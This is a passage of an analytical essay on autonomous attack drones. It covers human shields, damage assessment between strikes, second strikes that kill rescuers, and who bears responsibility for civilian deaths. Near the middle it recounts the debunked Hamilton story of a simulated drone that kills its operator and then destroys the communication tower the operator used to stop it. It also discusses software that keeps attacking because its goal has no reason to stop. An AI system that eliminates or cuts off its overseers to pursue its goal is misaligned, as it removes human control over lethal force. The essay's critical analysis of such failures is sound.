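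Lawyers disagree about how much the enemy's use of human shields should affect proportionality. The British military manual says that attackers must still take precautions to protect the shields, but may consider the enemy's unlawful conduct when they judge whether the expected harm is proportionate. Critics can reply that this gives hostages less protection because of their captors' crime. Voluntary shields are a harder case, because some lawyers consider that they are taking part in the fighting. A drone cannot tell whether somebody beside the radar is a volunteer, a hostage or a passer-by.

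Human shields can also stop attacks that people control. In November 2006, Israel warned that it would bomb the home of Mohammed Baroud, a militant commander in the Jabaliya refugee camp in Gaza. Hundreds of Palestinians gathered in and around the house, and the Israeli military called off the strike. The problem predates autonomous drones, but a fixed rule for aborting makes it worse because the enemy can learn exactly what triggers it. An army could keep the threshold secret, but an enemy who watched several drones turn away would probably work it out. A dressed-up dummy might be enough to stop an attack without putting anyone in danger.

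Letting the drone ignore suspected human shields would be dangerous, because its software cannot determine why people are near the target. It is better for the drone to abort and for the army to have a person investigate repeated aborts at the same place. An officer with a reconnaissance picture and an hour to think may find a time when the villagers are gone, or another way to disable the radar. If neither is possible, the officer can decide whether the radar justifies the danger to those particular people.

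## Deciding whether to strike again after a failed attack

Suppose nothing stops the drone in the radar case. It dives into the yard and explodes, and smoke hides the vehicle. The commander has another drone ready but doesn't know whether the first one destroyed the radar, scratched it or hit the house. The commander's assessment of the yard is also out of date, because everyone in the village has heard the explosion.

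### Finding out what the first drone did

A loitering munition destroys its camera along with itself, so even with a good link it cannot film the result for a damage assessment. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025), which reports to the UN, describes Russian videos of attacks on wind turbines that stop just as the drones are about to hit. The last frame from the yard might show the radar vehicle filling the screen, but it would not show whether the warhead exploded.

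Another source, often a second drone, therefore has to show the result. Calibre Defence's *Recce strike insights from Quantum Systems and Stark* describes an operation in which a Virtus loitering munition attacked a self-propelled howitzer, and a Vector reconnaissance drone assessed the damage. A separate observer can wait for the smoke to clear. If none is available, the next strike drone has to assess the damage in a few seconds during its approach.

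Damage is hard to assess even with a clear view. A fragment may have cut the cable to the antenna, leaving a useless radar that looks intact from above. If the radar stops transmitting, the strike may have destroyed it, or the crew may have switched it off. A burnt-out vehicle can still match the target profile, so a match doesn't show that the radar works.

Finding out what else the strike harmed usually takes much longer. In August 2026, the United States accepted that it had killed civilians in three incidents in Yemen in 2025, the first of them 16 months earlier. Airwars had referred all three to the US military. In the first, a strike on a home in Sanaa, the military counted five dead, more than the three or four in Airwars' initial report, so official investigators can add to what outsiders know. But no commander can wait months to decide on a second strike. Within minutes, the commander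 in the radar case can expect at most a picture of the house and of anyone lying in the yard.

### What a look is worth

Military analysts call the cautious approach "shoot, look, shoot". *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) describes an army that uses some of its weapons in a first round, assesses the damage, and uses the rest only against targets that survived. Washburn and Kress's *Shooting with Feedback* (2009) lists three possible benefits: fewer shots, a higher chance of destroying the target, and new information about the weapon itself.

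Suppose each drone has a 60% chance of destroying the radar (an invented figure). Three drones launched together would have a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, chance of destroying it and would cause three explosions in the village. If the commander launches them one at a time and can tell for certain after each strike whether the radar has been destroyed, the chance of success is still 94%. But the second drone is needed only 40% of the time and the third only 16%, so the average number of explosions falls to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56.

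Damage assessment can be wrong, as Jacobs and Gaver (1997) point out in *Probability models for battle damage assessment (simple shoot-look-shoot and beyond)*. *Optimality of the Greedy Shooting Strategy* (1997) studies a shooter who may not realise that a target is already dead. In the table below, the software matches 95% of working radar vehicles and 70% of wrecks to the profile. An observer correctly recognises 90% of working vehicles and mistakes 20% of wrecks for working ones.

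| What happens after the first strike | Missions with a second strike | Share of second strikes aimed at a wreck |
|---|---|---|
| A second drone always attacks | 100% | 60% |
| A second drone attacks if the vehicle matches the profile | 80% | 53% |
| An observer decides whether the radar still works | 48% | 25% |
| A perfect look | 40% | 0% |

Using the recognition software to assess damage is only slightly better than not checking at all. The observer does much better, but a quarter of the second strikes based on the observer's assessment would still endanger the village needlessly.

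Checking the damage before striking again also takes time, and the mathematical models leave out some of the risks of waiting. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* assumes that each round lasts long enough to assess the damage, and Washburn and Kress assume that nobody shoots back. A crew whose radar has survived may drive it away or fire at the observer. A commander whose aircraft will pass the village in four minutes therefore has a real reason to launch three drones at once. But the commander must then judge the danger from all three explosions beforehand, because there will be no time to reconsider after the first.

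### Why a second strike needs a new legal assessment

If the commander waits for the result of the first strike and then launches another drone, that is a second activation, and in the ICRC's view it needs its own judgement. The first approval is a poor substitute because the strike may have changed almost everything that approval was based on.

If the first drone disabled the radar beyond quick repair, the vehicle may no longer be a lawful target. The duty to verify the target also becomes more demanding if an observer is already overhead, because checking is then plainly feasible. An army would find it hard to justify sending the second drone on a timetable without looking at the observer's pictures.

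The crew's legal status may also have changed. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who are "hors de combat", or out of the fight. This includes soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and those who are unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. An operator lying unconscious beside the vehicle is therefore protected, while one with a cut hand who keeps tracking aircraft is still a lawful target.

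Article 41 does not by itself forbid a second strike on a working radar with a wounded soldier next to it, because the radar would be the target. Lawyers disagree about whether the expected harm to that soldier counts under the proportionality rule, which mentions only civilians. Giving that harm no weight would be strange, since the attacker may not deliberately kill the soldier. At the least, a commander who knows the soldier is there should look for a way to disable the radar without killing them.

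The protection applies if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that someone is out of the fight. This test is hard to apply to a jammed drone, as is the duty to cancel an attack, because nobody is watching. It would also be hard for software to tell a wounded soldier from one taking cover, and it may miss a person lying down. A rule to abort whenever the software detects a person would remove the need to tell them apart, but it wouldn't protect anyone the software missed.

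People who come to help have specific legal protection. The Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine cites the Fourth Geneva Convention's rules on civilian hospitals and the Protocol's rules on civil defence, which covers work such as firefighting and rescue. Neighbours without uniforms or marked vehicles are still civilians. Article 17 of the Protocol allows them to care for the wounded on their own initiative and forbids anyone to harm them for it, so a farmer who bandages an enemy radar operator has not joined the fighting. Onlookers are civilians too.

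### Second strikes that hit rescuers

The people who gather after an explosion can include rescuers and neighbours, as attacks in Ukraine show. The Commission found that Russian drone operators there repeatedly attacked ambulance crews and firefighters whose vehicles were visibly marked. In June 2025, drones hit a medical post in the village of Illinka and it caught fire. A fire brigade drove to the scene, and another drone dropped a grenade that damaged the fire engine. When a house in Dobra Nadiia caught fire that July, a second drone flew over and stopped the owner and her neighbours from putting it out. One ambulance in the Kherson region was repaired after an attack and damaged in another 12 days later.

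Human operators directed these attacks using live video from the drones' cameras, which the Commission said left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". Russian Telegram channels also carried threats against emergency workers before the attacks. The Commission looked into Russian allegations about Ukrainian drones too, but could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the territory and received no answers from Russia.

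On 2 November 2026, Russian guided bombs hit a former school and a shelter in the Ukrainian village of Komyshuvakha, where residents were waiting for humanitarian aid. Ukraine says at least 55 people died. ABC News' *Russia targets emergency crews at the site of a deadly strike* (2026) reports that six days later a Russian drone struck emergency workers at the same place, damaging equipment but injuring nobody. Ukrainian military intelligence says it has identified some of the Russian service members involved in the original bombing, which it describes as a "double tap", a repeated strike on the same place. The report does not suggest that the drone chose its own target.

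In Myanmar, military aircraft have returned within minutes to bomb rescuers and medics, according to the head of a UN investigative body quoted in Burma News International's *UN Body Warns Myanmar Junta Using 'Double-Tap' Airstrikes to Target First Responders*. He said the tactic violated humanitarian law and could be a war crime.

The sequence is especially clear in Kalogi, a town in Sudan, on 4 December 2025. Witnesses quoted in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025) said the first drone strike hit a kindergarten with more than 50 children inside. The second hit a crowd of more than 150 people, including relatives looking for missing children, and the third hit a hospital entrance where people had gathered to identify bodies. In UN News' *Sudan* (2025), the head of the World Health Organization put the toll at 114 dead, including 63 children. Neither account identifies who flew the drones. The strikes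 followed the crowd, which suggests but does not prove that somebody was watching.

Since operators apparently attacked rescuers on purpose, these cases are little evidence of how often an autonomous drone would do so. They do show that within minutes of an explosion, more civilians may be at the site than before, and that they have urgent reasons to stay. A second drone that attacks the same coordinates on a timer could kill them without anyone intending it.

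### The risk of three attempts

In the earlier estimate, there was an 8% chance that someone was near the yard after the sensor had detected nobody. Suppose that the explosion would injure or kill anyone there, so each attempt has an 8% chance of harming a civilian. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three of them harm nobody is 0.92³, or about 78%. The chance that at least one harms somebody is therefore

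1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22%.

With a perfect look after each strike, many missions would end after one or two attempts, and the chance would fall to about 12%.

Each extra drone may add less military gain, while the risk adds up. If the army launches all three drones without checking the result of each strike, the first has a 60% chance of destroying the radar, the second raises the total by 24 percentage points and the third by less than 10. But if the army checks after the first strike and confirms that the radar still works, the second drone's chance of success could again be 60%, so the commander might reasonably argue that the case for striking is as good as before.

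That argument assumes the first failure was bad luck. Suppose instead there is an even chance that jamming has disturbed the drones' navigation. A drone destroys the radar 90% of the time with undisturbed navigation and 30% of the time with disturbed navigation, so the average is still 60%. In 100 such missions, the first drone would fail five times with undisturbed navigation and 35 times with disturbed navigation. After one failure, the chance that the navigation is disturbed is therefore 35/40, or about 88%, and the next drone's chance of success is only 37.5%. This is the kind of discovery about the weapon that Washburn and Kress have in mind. Disturbed navigation also endangers the house, which a drone may hit if it lands 40 m from the vehicle.

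Other causes of failure can also recur. In Zaporizhzhia, a second drone with the same software on the same route might well have hit the same building as the first.

A failed first attack can also change the danger to civilians in a second. After the first explosion, the chance that someone is near the yard might rise from 30% to 60% as neighbours run to help, while smoke cuts the sensor's detection rate from 80% to 40%. In 100 such cases, someone would be there in 60, and the sensor would miss them in 36. It would also detect nobody in the 40 cases where the yard was empty. If the sensor detected nobody, there would therefore still be a 36/76, or 47%, chance that someone was there. People might also flee. If that cut the starting chance to 10%, the air stayed clear and the sensor detected nobody, the chance that someone was there would be only 2%.

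| What happens after the first explosion | Risk of the first attempt | Risk of each later attempt | Chance that three attempts harm someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes and the attempts are independent | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| The same hidden person is there every time, or nobody is | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| People flee | 8% | 2% | 12% |
| Neighbours come to help and smoke hides them | 8% | 47% | 74% |

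The 22% figure is therefore only a starting point. It is too high if the only person at risk is someone who may be under the shed roof, and far too low if the explosion draws rescuers.

The balance of harm can change just as sharply. Left intact, the radar would cause an expected 0.4 deaths among airmen over 20 flights, so a first strike with a 60% chance of success would prevent 0.24 deaths and cause about 0.15. By the second attempt, half the flights may have passed, leaving 0.2 expected deaths to prevent, and a strike with a 37.5% chance of success would prevent only 0.075. That strike would cause about 0.38 deaths, given a 47% chance that somebody is in the yard, a 60% chance that the blast kills that person and the same danger to the house as before. A commander who counted the airmen and the villagers equally could justify the first strike but would have to refuse the second.

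### Goals that give a system no reason to stop

A planning program that is working as designed, but scored only on destroying the radar, would still recommend the second strike. Even a 1% chance of success raises its expected score, and neither harm to the villagers nor the loss of drones lowers it.

Glazebrook and Washburn (2004) say in their review, *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, that mathematical work on repeated shots generally aims to maximise the average number or value of targets killed. That goal is reasonable for studying how an army should use its ammunition, but unsafe to put into an autonomous drone. *Probabilistic shoot-look-shoot combat models* defines shoot-look-shoot as repeated shots "until the target is hit" and treats a maximum number of shots as a separate limit.

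Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a control protocol with a similar loop for autonomous weapons. The weapon attacks, assesses the damage, and repeats the process if the target is still hostile. It must check the target again each time and must not attack one that has surrendered. But the protocol's main steps set no limit on attempts, and it leaves the overall judgement of proportionality to the people who deploy the weapon. If those people have no link to the weapon, nobody reconsiders that judgement between attempts.

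One remedy is to subtract points for civilian harm. Suppose destroying the radar earns ten points and each expected death subtracts 20. The first attempt scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 3, so the drone attacks. The second scores 0.375 × 10 − 0.38 × 20 = −3.85, so it stops. But if the program keeps using the old estimate of 0.15 deaths, the second attempt scores 0.75 and the drone attacks again. The penalty works only for harm included in the program's estimate, and someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be. With a penalty of five, the drone would strike again even with the correct estimate.

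In a widely repeated story from 2023, a penalty failed in another way. Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a drone that had to destroy air-defence missile sites. A human operator had the final say over each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator for getting in the way, because its training favoured destroying the sites. After the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

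None of this happened, even in a simulation. The Air Force said it had never run such a test, and Hamilton said he had misspoken. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the conference's organiser, the Royal Aeronautical Society, said Hamilton had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but found no evidence for the original account. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

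The story is therefore not evidence about how any real drone behaves. It illustrates a weakness of penalties, since a rule against one harmful shortcut may not prevent another. But the imagined drone understood what its operator and the tower were for, which a drone that only compares vehicles with a target profile could not do. Such a drone is more likely to fail by continuing to attack a wreck because nothing in its instructions counts against doing so.

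A hard limit on attempts is much simpler. A drone limited to one attempt cannot strike again, whatever its estimates. But the limit is crude, because a limit of one would block a justified second attempt on an undamaged radar in an empty yard, while a limit of three would allow two further strikes even if a crowd was present. A limit also does not make the first attempt any safer.

The third option is to return the decision to a person after every failed strike. A person can consider things that the program leaves out, such as an ambulance on the road or aircraft that have already passed. But jamming may prevent the drone from contacting that person, and automation bias may lead a tired officer to approve whatever appears on the screen. Human approval protects rescuers only if the person giving it wants to protect them, and the operators in Ukraine attacked ambulances that they could see.

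For the radar case, the safest arrangement is to allow one attempt and require a person to approve any further strike, based on a new picture of the yard. If nobody can get that picture or respond in time, there should be no second strike. A working radar will sometimes survive as a result. An army that cannot accept this should say so before launch and assess the combined danger of several strikes, instead of leaving a program to decide whether to continue.

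### Drones in waves and groups

Limits on attempts are harder to enforce when an army sends many drones. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, flew in a silent group of about six. Meduza reports that Russia launched such drones at the city in waves, and that some exploded while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. If the drones really had no way to communicate, later ones could not have received any report that an earlier one had hit its target, missed it or left a live warhead on the ground.

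Suppose six silent drones set out for the radar at one-minute intervals. Each is allowed one attempt, and each sees a yard that looks empty but has an 8% chance of containing somebody. Every drone keeps to its limits, but together they have a 39% chance (1 − 0.92⁶) of harming someone, even before allowing for rescuers. The last drone might arrive five minutes after the radar has stopped working, just as neighbours are carrying the crew to a car. It would have only the commander's original instructions and a few seconds of its own video.

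Sharing information between the drones could help. Under Musandu's protocol, weapons would exchange time-stamped records that list each target as active, dormant, neutralised or undetermined. A drone could then break off if its target was listed as neutralised. But the enemy may jam the exchange or use the transmissions to find the drones. Sharing records also spreads mistakes. If the first drone to look through the smoke wrongly lists the radar as active, the other five may attack a wreck. The army also has to decide before launch what a drone should do if it hears nothing from the others, just as it does for a drone that loses contact with its supervisor.

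The safer default is for one drone to attack while the others wait over open ground. The waiting drones then end their flights there unless a person or a reliable observer confirms that the radar still works. The army would lose more drones this way, because those waiting may run out of battery or be easier to shoot down. If it won't accept those losses and sends all six to attack, it has to assess them as a single attack. A commander who counts the higher chance of destroying the radar must also count the danger from six explosions and from any unexploded warheads lying in the yard when the rescuers arrive.

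## Who is responsible when civilians are killed

Suppose one of the six drones kills a neighbour who has run into the yard to help. Her family may want to know who is to blame, see somebody on trial, hear the government admit that it broke the law, or receive money to replace her income. They might get one of these without the others, because each depends on different evidence.

### Blame, guilt, state liability and compensation

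Devitt (2022), who studies responsibility in military teams of people and machines, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of moral blame. On this account, people are blameworthy if their action was faulty and was the cause of the harm, or a significant part of the cause. They may have meant the harm, foreseen it and done nothing to prevent it (recklessness), or failed to consider that it was likely (negligence). They must also have understood the situation, been able to act and been free to decide, though a lack of understanding does not excuse them if they kept themselves ignorant.

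To convict someone, a prosecutor has to prove a particular crime beyond reasonable doubt, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A state is liable if its conduct broke international law, even if nobody committed a crime. It may then owe compensation, but governments also make payments without admitting a breach.

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military concluded that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they had not meant to attack a hospital. It paid about $6,000 for each person killed. According to a book that Devitt cites, 12 of the 16 people involved received punishments such as removal from command or a letter of reprimand. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible but never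 got an answer.

### The case against each candidate

| | What moral blame requires | What a criminal conviction requires | When they have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Saw or should have seen the danger, and had the time and freedom to act | Meant to attack civilians, or knew that clearly excessive harm would follow | Rarely; the state usually pays for its soldiers |
| Commander | Launched without proper checks or limits | Intent or knowledge, as for the operator, or a failure to control subordinates who committed crimes | Rarely; the state usually pays |
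| Programmer | Hid a dangerous fault or failed to look for one | Knowingly or deliberately helped others commit a crime | Rarely; claims usually go to the employer |
| Manufacturer | Sold a weapon whose limits it concealed or never tested | Impossible at the International Criminal Court, which tries only people; possible in some national courts | If a court finds the product defective or the company negligent |
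| State | Adopted weapons or procedures that made such deaths likely | Not available, because states do not stand trial for crimes | If its forces broke international law |

Programmers are especially hard to hold accountable because they may have written the code years before the war, in another country. Devitt draws on Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described four barriers to accountability for computers: many people contribute to a system, people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Suppose the drone attacked the lorry with the folded crane. One team chose the training images, another ran the tests, a manager cut the testing short and an officer accepted the results. Each may have made a small mistake that would have been harmless without the others.

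Manufacturers have legal protection in some countries. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* shields military contractors from many claims over design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it didn't know about but the contractor did. A company that concealed its drone's error rate could lose that protection.

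### Intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The two most relevant war crimes are deliberately attacking civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. The Protocol's proportionality rule does not require the harm to be "clearly" excessive, so an attack can be unlawful without being a war crime. In the radar case, the commander knew there was an 8% chance that someone was near the yard. Even if a court considered that risk excessive, the commander did not know that anyone would die.

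Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, can be enough for a war crimes conviction. In 2007, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga held that intent could include knowingly accepting a risk. Other ICC judges rejected this in 2009, and in Lubanga's appeal in 2014 the court required "virtual certainty". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had required less in the Galić case, holding that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless attacks but not negligent ones.

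Judges can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In 2007 the same tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, partly for rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995 that killed seven people. The rockets scattered bomblets and, at the range his forces fired them from, were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city. Judges might reason similarly about a commander who sends a drone with a very high error rate into a crowded town.

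Approving repeated missions makes their risk harder to dismiss. In the earlier search of the village, the drone had a 31% chance of hitting the wrong vehicle. Over ten such missions, the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle at least once is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 98%. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who approved all ten was virtually certain to hit a civilian vehicle. The defence would reply that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that each attack would probably not have hit one. No court appears to have settled this question for autonomous weapons.

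Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, concludes that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a drone kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. That is probably right for the ICC, but national law can punish a commander without proof of intent, through offences such as manslaughter or dereliction of duty. A death can also be foreseeable even if nobody was watching when it happened.

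### When commanders answer for others

Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds a commander responsible for a crime they did not order if forces under their effective control committed it because the commander failed to control them properly. This applies only if the commander knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation.

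Article 28's "should have known" standard is much easier to prove than the knowledge Article 30 requires. But Article 28 also requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no intent. If a soldier secretly loads a target profile for civilian buses and the commander ignores it, Article 28 applies as usual. If everyone acted in good faith and the software mistook a lorry for a radar, there is no underlying crime for the commander to answer for.

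Some lawyers would treat the weapon as a subordinate under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which covers command responsibility. The comparison is weak because nobody can discipline or court-martial a drone, although a commander can ground the whole type after the first wrong strike. A commander who keeps launching it after that knows about the fault, which strengthens a direct case against them under Article 30 and makes Article 28 less necessary.

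### What the state owes

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct that international law attributes to it breaches one of its obligations. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". In the radar case, soldiers launched the drone, so the attack is attributable to their state even though software picked the moment. The state can be responsible even if the family does not identify a guilty officer.

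State responsibility still requires a breach of international law. The rules on proportionality and precautions depend on what the attackers expected and what was feasible, so a state can argue that its commander took every proper step and the neighbour's death was an accident. Missing records hurt the neighbour's family most here, because the family needs them to challenge that argument.

Enforcement is also weak. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and only with their consent. In 2012 it confirmed that national courts must normally grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. The family of someone killed usually depends on its own government to bring a claim, or on the attacking government to pay voluntarily.

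### The responsibility gap argument

A responsibility gap is the claimed situation in which a machine causes a wrongful death and there is no person whom others can fairly blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the argument in 2004 for machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that nobody wrote.
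3. Its makers and users therefore cannot always predict or control what it does.
4. When such behaviour causes harm, it is unfair to blame them.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007, in *Killer Robots*, and drew a conclusion about whether armies may use them:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmer is not to blame for the choices of a truly autonomous weapon, especially after warning the army that it might attack the wrong targets.
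3. The commander is not to blame either, because the commander does not control which targets it chooses.
4. The machine cannot take the blame, because responsibility involves the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer.
5. Nobody can therefore take responsibility, so using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compared these weapons with child soldiers, who can act outside their commander's control but are not responsible enough to deserve full punishment.

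The argument applies poorly to the drone in the radar case. Its software does not learn during the flight, and testers can measure how often it mistakes a lorry for a radar. The commander can know how often searches like the one in the village end in a wrong hit, but not which lorry the drone will mistake. Sparrow was writing about much more independent machines, and accepted that responsibility for simpler weapons stays with the people who use them. The argument is stronger for systems that adapt as they fight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points to software that finds solutions its designers did not foresee, and to swarms in which no single drone makes the decision.

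### Three replies

The most direct reply is that whoever launches an unpredictable weapon is to blame for launching it. Martić could not have predicted where each bomblet would land, but the tribunal convicted him. Michael Schmitt likewise argues that a person who decides to send an autonomous weapon into battle remains accountable for that decision.

This reply works against premise 3 of Sparrow's argument, but it leaves some deaths without a culprit. If the commander confined the drone to the yard, checked the latest pictures and took a reasonable risk, there may be nobody to blame for the neighbour's death. It would then resemble a death from a carefully aimed shell that landed as somebody stepped outside. Such deaths are common in war, and people do not usually conclude that artillery is impermissible because nobody is to blame for them. So autonomy is not always the reason that a death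 has no culprit.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that designers can prevent the responsibility gap. They proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. A drone that cannot react to a child in the yard fails the tracking condition even if an officer is watching the video. It fails the tracing condition if nobody told the commander about its error rate and nobody else in the chain both understood that rate and accepted responsibility.

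Campaigners take a similar position. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva group that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. One weakness of tracing is that an army could satisfy it on paper by naming an officer who understands very little. Tracing also comes too late for a family whose relative has already been killed by a badly designed drone.

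Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, focuses more on that family. In 2016 she proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks by any weapon. The neighbour's relatives would have to show that the drone killed her, but would not have to prove what the commander knew.

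Payment could also change how armies behave, depending on the amount. The strike on the apparently empty yard carried 0.15 expected deaths. At the $6,000 that the United States paid for each death in Kunduz, that adds $900 to the expected cost of the strike, too little to affect an army's decision. At $1 million per death it adds $150,000, enough to make a second reconnaissance flight look cheap. Rich states might still treat the payments as a fee for killing, and no treaty yet obliges them to pay. Payment would not satisfy Sparrow either, because he wants somebody to bear the blame. But payment is the only one of the three replies that gives the family anything when everyone has acted carefully.

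### When the nearest person takes the blame

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, but there is also a danger that the wrong person is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this second problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they could barely influence, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

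Devitt discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, reclassified it as "other" at 1.5 seconds, and sounded an alert only at 0.2 seconds. The driver had been looking at her phone and seized the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision. The year before, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. It had also made the safety system less sensitive because of false alarms. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

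The driver was at fault, and Devitt accepts that the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road. But she argues that Uber should have known what would happen, because researchers have understood since the Second World War that people who monitor a reliable system lose concentration. She contrasts "bad apples", who kill deliberately, with "cooked apples", decent personnel whose organisation puts them in a position where they cannot act responsibly. Others may blame these personnel unfairly, or they may blame themselves for deaths they had little chance of preventing.

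Devitt suggests interviewing operators about whether they felt responsible, free to use their own judgement and able to act at each point in a decision. An army could do this during exercises to find out, before anyone is killed, whether its supervisors feel in charge of a drone's dive that they cannot stop. The answers would be poor evidence of guilt after a real strike, because people who trust a machine too much may feel less responsible than they are.

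### A drone that could not abort

If the drone had no abort rule and no radio link, nobody can blame an operator for failing to stop it. Responsibility then falls on the people who decided to launch the drone and the people who bought it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The officials who did this review should have asked what would happen if a child came near the target.

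The commander is to blame if a drone with an abort function was available, or if the latest picture was too old. A criminal conviction is unlikely, because the commander expected an empty yard. The family's best claim is against the state, for choosing a means of attack that endangered civilians more than a feasible alternative would have. If there was no alternative and the danger was small compared with the military advantage, even that claim may fail.

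### An operator with 2.7 seconds

Now suppose the drone had a radio link, and its supervisor had 2.7 seconds to call off the attack but did nothing. Under Devitt's conditions, the supervisor is to blame only if they could have stopped the drone. With a slow link, even an alert supervisor would almost certainly have failed.

A supervisor who was looking at a phone was at fault, and the army could punish the inattention. But the inattention did not cause the death if the link was too slow for even an attentive person to abort the strike in time. With a faster link, someone paying attention might just have managed it. An investigator therefore needs to know the actual delay that day, rather than the manufacturer's advertised figure.

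If a supervisor cannot react in time to abort a strike, whoever designed the arrangement is more responsible for the civilian deaths than the supervisor is. A commander who knew this but called the attack "supervised" to get it approved used the supervisor to take the blame. It would be fairer to blame a supervisor who saw children on the road 29 seconds before impact and decided not to act. If that supervisor wanted the children to die, the decision could also be murder or a war crime.

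### A drone that chose another target

If the drone attacked a vehicle beside the barn after the radar had gone, investigators should first compare the strike with the limits people had set.

If the commander allowed the drone to attack any radar vehicle in the village, its switch to a second vehicle was part of the plan. The plan carried a known risk of a wrong match, and the commander is to blame for accepting that risk if the search was too wide. If the second vehicle was a real enemy radar but nobody had checked who lived next to the barn, the drone hit a lawful target, but the state may still have breached its duty to take precautions.

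The commander has a much stronger defence if the limits covered only the yard and the software ignored them. Investigators would then look at the developers and testers. A programmer who knew that the drone could leave its search area, and hid this to win the contract, was at least reckless. If nobody knew, investigators need to ask whether reasonable testing would have revealed the fault. In either case the strike is attributed to the state, because its soldiers launched the weapon, but a state that tested the drone properly has a better argument that it broke no rule.

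### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

No court has ruled on the strike of 6 July 2026, and the published evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. If the reconstruction is right, somebody chose the petrol station as the destination, and the legal questions begin with that choice.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. A prosecutor might not need to answer that question. If the person who chose the station knew that it served only civilians, deliberately attacking it would be a war crime even if they hoped nobody was there. The crime lies in directing the attack at a civilian object, so it would not matter that the drone hit a building before it reached the propane tanks, and the AI's role would barely matter.

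The case is harder if the station supplied military vehicles and the attackers knew it. The station might then have been a lawful target, and the prosecutor would have to prove that somebody knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Propane tanks exploding in a city could obviously kill people nearby, but the court would need to know what the attackers believed about the station's military use and how many people they expected to be there.

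The people who developed and tested the drone may be partly responsible for its failure to get round the building. If drones had hit buildings in earlier tests over the city and the team carried on regardless, that would be evidence of recklessness. But the team may not have known, because drones without antennas send back no results. Building them without antennas looks like the kind of self-imposed ignorance that does not excuse anyone morally, although it may still defeat a charge that requires knowledge.

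Russia could be liable even if none of these people were identified. If its forces launched the drone, Ukraine could argue that they attacked a civilian object, or that they breached the duty to take precautions by using a weapon in a city with no way to recall it. Russia could reply that the station was a military objective and that jamming left no better option.

The ICC can try war crimes committed in Ukraine even though Russia never joined the court. In 2024 it issued warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over strikes on the power grid. Those cases concern a campaign of strikes, which leaves more evidence of a plan than a single strike does. Families can submit claims for the death of a close relative to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. The register records claims but does not pay them. In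 December 2025 states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide the amounts of compensation.

### The accountability clauses in the UN text

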